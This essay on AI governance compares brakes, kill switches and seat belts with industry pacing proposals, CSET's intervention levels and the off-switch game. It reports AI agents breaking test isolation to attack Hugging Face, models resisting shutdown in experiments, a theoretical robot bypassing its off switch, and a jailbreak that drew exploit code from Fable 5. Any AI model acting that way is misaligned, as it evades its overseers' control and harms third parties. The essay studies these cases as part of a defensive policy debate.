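### An emergency brake for one system

In May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed that the law require "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water supplies and city traffic. The company compared them to the brakes in lifts, school buses and high-speed trains. Under the proposal, the government would decide which systems were risky enough to need brakes, and operators would have to test the brakes regularly. The systems would also run only in licensed data centres, as a second layer of protection.

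Unlike a brake pedal, a lift's emergency brake works without anyone having to notice the danger. If the lift descends too fast, a speed-sensing device triggers metal jaws that grip the guide rails. This works because measuring speed is enough to detect the danger, and because a lift stuck between floors is inconvenient but safe.

An AI system that runs a grid may not meet either condition. It could be making bad decisions while every reading looks normal, and switching it off might cause the blackout the operator was trying to avoid. The operator would need an immediate replacement, such as older control software or staff who still know how to run the grid by hand. Still, Microsoft's proposal is much more modest than the other brake arguments. It concerns one system with one owner, who has its own good reasons to avoid a blackout, and a law that bound every operator would give none of them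 an advantage.

Four months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the phrase into their outline for an AI law, where it now meant telling people that an AI was making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. Those measures may be a good idea, but they have little in common with a lift's brake. Congress enacted neither version, and the debate has since moved from single systems to the whole industry. By the end of November 2026, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, was saying that "there is no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

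### An industry without a brake pedal

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC's Newsnight that the AI industry has "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". MyJoyOnline's report of the interview noted that he did not explain how to build one. He pointed instead to the oil industry of a century ago, which governments eventually regulated well enough that people no longer had to worry about the personalities of the men who ran it.

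Clark was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. That month, he and a colleague, Marina Favaro, wrote that Claude was producing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software. They argued for a pause in development, but only if several leading companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

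Taken literally, Clark was wrong about his own company. Anthropic can stop at any time, and it later delayed pretraining (the first long stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. So every car has a brake pedal, but the industry lacks one that slows all the cars at once.

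The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", dated July 28, 2026, had 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies by the next day. Mowshowitz gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time", that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop them.

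The signatories asked for tools to use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), not for an immediate slowdown. In a car, this would be a request to fit a brake pedal without specifying who should press it or when. Mowshowitz thinks so many senior people signed because of this restraint and because the letter used "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By a rough count that relied on LinkedIn for company sizes, the first day's signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

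Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, found the letter too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 percent or a 90 percent chance of disaster, the authorities would close it immediately. Its engineers, he added, would look odd if they began a joint statement with the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft and thinks this was necessary to get the signatures.

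### Two firms and no shared pedal

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Two firms share a market worth 10. If they go at the same pace, each gets 5. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 9 and the other gets 1. Racing is also dangerous, and each firm that races adds 2 to the expected losses of both firms. The payoffs are then:

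| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| Firm A races | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (7 against 5) or races (1 against −1). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by slowing. Both firms know the danger, and both may have excellent brakes.

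A fine of 3 for racing would solve the problem, because each firm would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did. A promise to slow down would not be enough, since each firm would still gain 2 by breaking it. Each would want to check on the other, which is difficult when the most advanced models have not been released.

The result also depends on how bad the danger is. If each racing firm added 5 to everyone's losses instead of 2, a firm that raced alone would get 4, less than the 5 it would get if both slowed. Against a racing rival, it would get −4 by slowing and −5 by racing. A company that believed the danger was this great would therefore stop racing on its own, out of self-interest. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, arguing that people on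 track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took the opposite view in February 2026, when the company dropped a promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. Nolan reports him saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. In the payoff table, by contrast, each firm that slows makes everybody a little safer. Kaplan would be right if a single racer were enough to cause the disaster and would cause it at about the same time whether or not Anthropic stopped. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the total risk falls when one leading company drops out, which nobody has measured.

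The real situation involves more firms and countries than the table shows. The table also doesn't include the public as a player, although the public would suffer from an accident.

Competition might reward caution too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic for a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. In the example, raising the value of slowing down by more than 2 would change the outcome. Recruits may well reward a company for publishing its safety tests, but they seem less likely to reward it for falling behind. Amodei accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,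 thinks this makes the strategy a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

### What Amodei asks for

The September essay argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face incident showed what badly aligned agents will do. Amodei insists that "pacing does not mean halting". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

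His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, as some banks do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because the law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step matters most for the prisoner's dilemma, because the evaluators would let each company check whether the others were keeping their word. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for anyone else.

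*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The headline was premature, because the companies had only endorsed slowing down. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but VandeHei and Allen point out that there was no new law by December.

On November 30 Amodei followed up with an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace frontier AI development. It would also let the government block a training run or a release. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that period, a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one.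 Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod". In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, and if operators push them in far enough, each split causes fewer than one more on average and the reaction dies away. Recursive self-improvement is a similar chain reaction, so the image suits it better than a brake does. But the image misleads about what a waiting period does, because each generation of models would still help to improve the next as much as before, only after a longer interval.

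*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Häggström gets 84 days for the 14-day wait by assuming six more generations of models and no progress while each company waits. On the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 360 days, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably depends on how useful the older model is, which a company could test. Both calculations also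 rely, at least implicitly, on an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive, which is far less certain.

Häggström also uses a car metaphor, in which the car is doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay he thought 85 km/h would have been fairer. With the reaction time and brakes used above, slowing from 90 to 85 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 82 metres to about 75. Häggström says the car should stop, because neither 50 nor 85 km/h is slow enough to save a driver who can hardly see a hand held out in front.

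He is right if the fog is that thick, but Amodei thinks that researchers can see further, and that today's models help them see further still. Slowing down made little sense in 2023, he writes, because studying the weak models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now the models can deceive and cheat, and researchers can learn from them how to prevent it. If the fog lifts as the car moves slowly forward, stopping completely means giving up a clearer view, but otherwise driving slowly only postpones the fall.

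In an OpenAI memo published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. This is closer to a series of locked gates on a road than to a brake. Unlike speed limits, the gates address how capable the models are, but somebody would have to decide where to put them and what counts as proof.

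### Rivals, incumbents and the cost of delay

Many American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down would let China take the lead, since its open-weight models, as Axios notes, are closing the gap. Amodei shares this fear, which is one of his reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep American export controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety. He also argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

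A country that is six months ahead can lose four months of its lead by slowing down and still be in front, provided that its rivals don't speed up or steal its models in the meantime. Companies have less room to slow down, since American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Amodei puts it in the passage that Lotz quotes. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, questions whether the lead is worth having if the race itself is what makes AI dangerous. He fears that "no nation will win". This is a good answer to people who think the winner may lose control of its AI, but it doesn't address the view that this risk is tiny.

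David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, raised a different objection in September, arguing that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He also accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). After the November essay he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favour.

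According to VandeHei and Allen, he reasons that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs. If an audit costs 5 million dollars, a company with sales of 10 billion would spend 0.05 percent of its sales on it, while a start-up with sales of 10 million would spend half of its sales. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. That is a reason to include start-ups in the rules, which makes their costs more of a problem. A better reply is that the waiting period, at least, applies only to new frontier models with much greater capabilities, which a firm making small custom models doesn't have. The same could be true of the audits, depending on how Congress drafts the law.

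Each company could slow down by itself, but the payoff table shows that it would lose by doing so. The same table complicates Amodei's case, because it also describes two firms that want to keep their prices high, with "charge a high price" in place of "slow". Each firm would gain by undercutting the other, so both would like a binding agreement. Customers lose if the price agreement holds, whereas the public gains if the safety agreement holds and the danger is real. A sincere company and a would-be cartel would both ask the government to bind everyone at once, so we can't easily tell from the request which one is making it. Schumpeter would have seen less of a conflict, since the brakes he had in mind included cartels. He thought they could lead to more growth in the end than an "uncontrolled onward rush that cannot fail to be studded with catastrophes".

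The details of the proposal are better evidence of motive than the request itself. A company that wanted rules for its own protection would probably ask that compliance shield it from lawsuits and that federal law override stricter state laws. Amodei opposes the first and largely opposes the second, and Mowshowitz quotes those passages with approval. However, Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for everybody to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes this and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to who would set the pace.

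A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI, including some that make people safer. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He also thinks well-made AI systems will be among the best defences against badly made ones. His own point about bacteria supports the objection, because safety researchers would have learned much less if development had stopped in 2023.

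He replies that the balance has changed now that there are capable models to study. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but has seen AI agents speed up the best safety researchers so much that six more months "might decide how this goes". A waiting period can also exempt safety work. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so its safety researchers can use a new model from the first day. The exemption depends on the company telling the two kinds of research apart, but a better way to find a model's mistakes is often also a way to build a better model.

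## Kill switches: what there is to switch off, and who can do it

People use a kill switch when they no longer trust a machine at all, unlike a brake, which they use in a car they mean to keep driving. The familiar version is the emergency stop in a factory, a red button that a lathe operator can reach without taking a step. Pressing it stops only that lathe. The button stays down until somebody releases it, and releasing it doesn't restart the machine, so there is time to free a trapped sleeve.

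The stop button on a factory lathe works because there is one machine, everybody knows where it is, and it is harmless when stopped. The lathe also has no influence over the button. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper on halting AI agents from outside, includes this last condition in its definition, which places the ability to stop a process in the surroundings and not in the process itself.

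Some machines are dangerous to switch off. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet, for example, drops its load when the power fails. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compares escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents, and finds that stopping gets harder in roughly that order. Halting a chemical plant suddenly can cause the leak that the operators were trying to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others on the line.

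Even an escalator's stop button depends on somebody pressing it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. People also press such buttons for no good reason, which can injure riders.

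A dead man's switch on a train is a pedal or handle that the driver must keep holding down. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. Unlike an emergency stop, it doesn't need anybody to activate it, so it still works when the only person who could have raised the alarm is unconscious. It also causes some needless stops when a foot slips, and it doesn't help if the driver is awake but misses a signal.

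Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, reports a proposal by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that every data-centre chip should need a message each minute "from the authorities" and stop operating if none arrives. The difficulty is that a chip would also stop whenever a message was lost. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so if one message in a million were lost, each chip would stop by mistake about once every two years, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 140 mistaken stops a day. Engineers could let a chip wait for three missed messages in a row, which would prevent nearly all these stops but give a dangerous system two more minutes to run. A longer fault at the sender's end would still stop every chip at once.

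### Four places to intervene

*AI Kill Switches*, a briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in November 2026, describes several levels at which somebody could intervene in an AI system, from the hardware up to the software that lets a model act. There is no single off switch, and each level has what the briefing calls "intervention owners", the people with technical control over the switch at that level. They may not be the people who built the AI. An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. An engineer can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and can block one internet address or cut the links between many.

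The table sets out four levels with typical owners and effects.

| Level | Who holds the control | Narrow action | Blunt action | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | The cloud company or other operator | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the building | Other customers' work on the same machines |
| Networks | Internet providers, cloud companies, the victim's own technicians | Block one address | Cut the links between many addresses | All other traffic on those links |
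| Model access | The company that hosts the model | Close one account | Withdraw the model from everybody | Every product that relies on the model |
| Software that lets agents act | Whoever runs the software, and the owners of the accounts it uses | Cancel one password | Block the software everywhere | Honest users' agents, and jobs left half done |

A model only produces text. When an agent sends an email, a separate program, which engineers call a harness, reads the model's output and sends the message from an account whose password it holds. Perez points out that the harness is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it, whatever the model produces. Somebody can cancel the password, close the account or cut the connection.

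An intervention can also stop short of a full shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of options, from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it or ending it, with controls that the agent cannot tamper with. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing its effects when necessary. A factory stop button has no equivalent to this, because a stopped lathe leaves little behind except a spoiled piece of metal.

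### One attack, run in three ways

Suppose that a criminal has set an AI agent to break into the networks of small firms and encrypt their files for ransom.

A criminal's agent is easiest to stop when he is an ordinary customer of the company that hosts the model. The company can close his account, which cuts the agent off from the model that generates its next step, without affecting anyone else. Acting at the other levels would be clumsier. Blocking his internet address works only until he finds another one, and may cut off a whole office that shares it. Blocking his harness hampers everyone who uses the same program honestly, and he can switch to a different one. Disconnecting a chip would probably achieve nothing, because a popular model runs on many chips and his next request would go to another. To stop him at the data centre, the operator might have to turn off so much of it that thousands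 of other customers lost service too.

Now suppose the agent has installed its harness on a victim's servers, which the developer doesn't control, and still sends requests to the hosted model. The developer can cut off access if it can pick out the agent's requests from millions of others. But programs the agent has already started don't need the model and will go on encrypting files. Someone who controls the servers has to end those programs and cancel the stolen passwords. The victim's technicians can also unplug the servers from the network, which protects other firms but not the files on the servers. Cutting the power would stop the encryption at once, but it would also halt the victim's business and might erase traces of where else the agent had been.

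Something like this happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, set up a message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which had the most control over the agents, traced it to them four days later. Until then, OpenAI did not know there was anything to switch off, and Hugging Face could only defend its own network.

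An open-weight model leaves even fewer options. The criminal runs it on computers he controls, so the developer has no account to close and cannot recall his copy. He also controls the harness. His victims can still change the passwords he has stolen, and his internet provider can disconnect him once somebody has identified him, unless he routes his traffic through other people's machines. If he rents his chips, the cloud company can end the rental, but if he keeps them at home, the police have to find them.

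Closing an account is the best measure in the easiest case but can't be done in the hardest. Cutting the power to every data centre would stop the hosted model and many rented copies of the open-weight one, but it would also stop most of the internet and would not affect the computer under the desk. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since you "literally unplug a cable", but that doing it worldwide is "an almost impossible thing to do".

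Feldgoise and colleagues conclude that different incidents need different switches, sometimes several at once. Unlike someone switching off a lathe, whoever gives the order must first find out where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Somebody must then check that it worked.

### What else goes off

Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to draft letters and to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. If the developer withdraws the model, the letters can wait, but a doctor who has come to rely on the warnings may take their absence to mean that a prescription is safe. The hospital is better off if the screen clearly shows that the check is not running, and better still if a pharmacist or an older program can take over.

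If a firm's agent is stopped halfway through moving customer accounts from one database to another, some accounts may be duplicated and others lost. In ordinary databases, engineers have long prevented this by treating a set of changes as a single transaction and reversing all of them if it doesn't finish. But Perez reports that many agents now in use lack such safeguards. An orderly shutdown would let the agent finish or undo its current job and take no new ones. That is sensible if the agent is merely unreliable, but it gives a hostile agent time to do more damage.

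The disruption also affects how soon people are willing to act. As with a filter's threshold, how sure they need to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a shutdown would prevent harm H from a real attack but cause harm C itself, it is worthwhile when the probability that the attack is real is above C/H.

Suppose that the attack would do $100 million in damage and that any of the available switches would stop it. Closing a suspicious account by mistake might cost $1,000, so closing it makes sense if the chance of an attack is greater than 1 in 100,000. If the only available switch turns off a data centre and costs $20 million to use, the operator should be more than 20 percent sure, and becoming that sure may take hours. Operators therefore tend to use a blunt switch later, even if it works instantly.

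### When a machine would leave its switch alone

Unlike a lathe, an AI agent might try to prevent people from switching it off. It could do this without fearing death, because an agent built to reach some goal will usually do worse at it if somebody switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a theoretical paper that Russell co-wrote, examines the conditions under which a machine would have no reason to disable its switch.

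Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether the human would want the action it is considering. It can act at once, which bypasses the switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

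0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

If it defers to a human who never errs, the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Deferring is better by 2, because the human has information the robot lacks. Being switched off isn't one of the robot's goals, but the robot does better if it is switched off when the action would turn out badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate allows that the action could turn out well or badly.

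Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × (−20) × q = 9 − 11q.

This is more than 7 only while q is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. A human who wrongly stops or allows one action in five would give the robot a reason to bypass the switch for the human's own good. Needless stops account for 9 of the 11 points lost, and bad actions that the human lets through account for the other 2.

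The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's error rate. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1q, so deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 2 percent of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has information about what it is supposed to do that the toddler lacks, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

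In later work, whether the robot allows a shutdown also depends on both its own uncertainty and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, and advises against building AI on models that don't account for uncertainty.

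The theory makes the large assumptions that the human has preferences that numbers can represent, sees what the robot plans to do, and chooses at least roughly in line with those preferences. I also simplified the theory by using a fixed error rate q. In the paper's version, people err less often when more is at stake.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the robot's goal is what is best for the human. People would want a kill switch mainly for a system that turned out to have a different goal, and the theorem gives no assurance about such a system. Perez reports that some models have not always accepted shutdown in experiments, although the situations were artificial and show only that this can happen. He concludes that, in practice, the control should be put where the agent cannot alter it, as in the factory.

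### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led to the withdrawal of a leading AI model from all its users. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another DeepLearning.AI article, calls this the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order requiring it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its other models on.

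Mythos came back first, on June 26, when the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use it (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Fortune). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after it went offline.

Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code to exploit them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, speaking for the government's side, said the method enabled a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested could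 produce the same exploit, including weaker Anthropic models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests are right, turning off Fable removed very little danger, because the order did not cover the other models.

In CSET's terms, this was an intervention at the level of model access. It was blunt because the government wanted to exclude only some users, and the company had no control fine enough to do that. The government also had no switch of its own, so it sent a letter and Anthropic's staff switched off access. That would not have worked on an open-weight model or with a company that ignored the letter.

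The order did give the government leverage. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

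### Whether an imperfect switch is worth having

Most AI systems that cause harm seem to keep running. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where AI acted physically or on its own, as in vehicles and robots, the usual obstacle was the lack of a technical way to stop it. For fraud, deepfakes and similar harms, the obstacle was more often that nobody had clear authority to stop the system. The 80 percent figure may be too high, since an incident that somebody stops early is less likely to end up in a database of harms.

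*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, bases its case on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A switch at OpenAI would not by itself have ended the incident sooner, because the company first had to realise that the agents were its own. Better monitoring might have ended it sooner. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before the agent committed them, which is useful if somebody is watching and the steps are slow enough for them to intervene.

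Critics worry that people will hear "kill switch" and stop asking such questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the idea's assumptions: that people can identify the danger in time, that it is confined to parts they can reach, and that stopping it won't create a greater hazard. These assumptions all hold for a lathe, so someone who pictures a lathe will probably assume they hold for AI too.

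False confidence could cancel out the benefit of a switch. If a switch works in half of all emergencies, but companies feel so safe that they run into twice as many, just as many disasters will happen as before. A switch that works with probability s stops helping once the number of emergencies grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). That factor is 10 for a switch that works nine times in ten, but only 1.25 for one that works one time in five. The argument is therefore strongest against unreliable switches that companies advertise as reliable. Nobody has measured s for AI, or how much the promise of a switch changes what companies do.

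Unlike the riders on the Somerville escalator, a company may also have reason not to use a working switch. Vermeer told Hall that "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown costs the company money and lets its competitors gain ground.

The opposite danger is that the wrong person presses the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the idea of a kill switch as science fiction. A switch that could stop every copy of a model used in hospitals and banks would be an attractive target, though the headline exaggerates. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

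Governments can abuse a switch too. Rozenshtein thinks the Fable order had a plausible legal basis, but he criticises it as a letter without standards, based on disputed facts, against a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Whatever the government's motives, a power to turn off a company's main product at a few hours' notice could also be used to punish that company. It is possible to support the power and still want limits on it, as Anthropic's own chief executive had done days earlier when he argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

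These objections are much weaker against narrow switches. If a hosting company wrongly closes an account, the mistake affects one customer, who can appeal. A technician who cancels an agent's password can issue another. Mistakes with such controls do so little harm that staff can use them on suspicion alone, and they can test them regularly. Anyone may stop an escalator because a mistaken stop usually does little harm. Letting more people shut down a model that millions rely on makes a timely stop more likely, but it also raises the risk of a malicious one.

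## Seat belts: protection that works after something has gone wrong

Brakes, guardrails and kill switches all act on a machine or its path. A seat belt instead restrains the person inside the car, so it matters only when the other devices have failed or nobody used them in time.

For that person, a crash consists of two collisions. The car hits a wall, and an instant later the driver, who is still moving at the car's old speed, hits the car. The belt acts in between, by letting the body stop over a longer distance. The average deceleration is

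a = v²/2d

where v is the speed and d is the distance over which the body stops. Suppose the car was doing 50 km/h. A belted driver who stops over 60 centimetres, while the front of the car crumples and the belt stretches, undergoes about 16 times the acceleration of gravity. An unbelted driver who stops within 5 centimetres against the steering column undergoes nearly 200 times. The crash was just as likely in both cases, and the car was going just as fast.

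### Before, during and after

Vehicle engineers use "active safety" for preventive measures, such as good steering and brakes, and "passive safety" for protective ones, such as belts, airbags and a strong body shell. The American physician William Haddon's more detailed matrix has rows for the time before, during and after the event, and columns for the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. Hosking, Ameratunga and colleagues (2011), in *A life course approach to injury prevention*, fill it in for car crashes. Seat belts take up three cells of the middle row, because the belt is part of the vehicle, wearing it is up to the person, and the law requiring its use is part of the surroundings. The table below sets some of their examples beside an invented AI accident.

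| Phase | Car crash | AI agent that corrupts a hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Good brakes, speed limits, driver skill | Testing, narrow permissions, trained staff |
| During | Belts, airbags, median barriers | Separate networks that keep the errors from spreading |
| After | First aid, ambulances, treatment | Restoring a backup, warning patients, paying compensation |

Haddon used "passive" differently, for measures that protect people without any action on their part, the kind he preferred. An airbag is passive in both senses, but a manual seat belt is passive only in the engineering sense, because somebody has to fasten it.

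A simple formula shows what each device changes:

expected harm = probability of the event × harm if it happens

A seat belt reduces the harm from a crash without making a crash less likely. Brakes mainly make a crash less likely, although a driver who brakes too late still hits the wall more slowly. A guardrail makes a car less likely to go over a cliff. People usually use a kill switch once trouble has begun, so it reduces the harm by ending the event sooner.

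Halving the probability of a crash reduces risk as much as halving the harm it causes, and doing both leaves a quarter of the original risk. To make crashes rarer, engineers have to know what causes them, but a seat belt helps whether the driver fell asleep, skidded on ice or was hit by a drunk driver. That is a good reason to want protective measures for AI, since nobody can list all the ways an AI system might go wrong.

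### From the patent to the habit

Advocates like the seat belt because it is cheap, has saved many lives and did not ruin the car industry. It also took most of a century to catch on. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history from the German patent office (DPMA), dates the first patent for a safety belt to 1903. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejection seats, designed the modern three-point belt. Volvo delivered the first car with his belt as standard on August 13, 1959, and let anyone use the design for free. By Volvo's account, most customers and other carmakers took years to recognize its value. In 1967, Volvo presented data on every collision involving one of its cars in Sweden over one year, which showed that belts reduced injuries by about 50 to 60 percent.

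In the United States, Chrysler and Ford began offering belts in 1955, at extra cost. Ford promoted a "safety car" in 1956, but it sold badly, and carmakers kept citing it as proof that "speed sells and safety does not", according to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*. The blog post *Why Does the Auto Industry Oppose Safety Improvements?* names General Motors' head of engineering, Charles Chayne, among the loudest opponents. By the time Studebaker made belts standard in 1963, six states and the District of Columbia had already passed laws requiring them, Time's *The Belts Have Fastened* reported. The rest of the industry followed in January 1964, "prodded by legislation and overwhelming public pressure", as the lawyer Ralph Nader put it. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) blamed car design for deaths that the industry had blamed on drivers. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government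 power to set safety standards, and from 1968 new cars had to have lap and shoulder belts in front.

Most people then didn't wear their seat belts. According to the motoring club AAA Northeast, carmakers next tried an interlock in 1973 that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement the following year. In the early 1980s, only about 14 percent of Americans regularly wore a seat belt.

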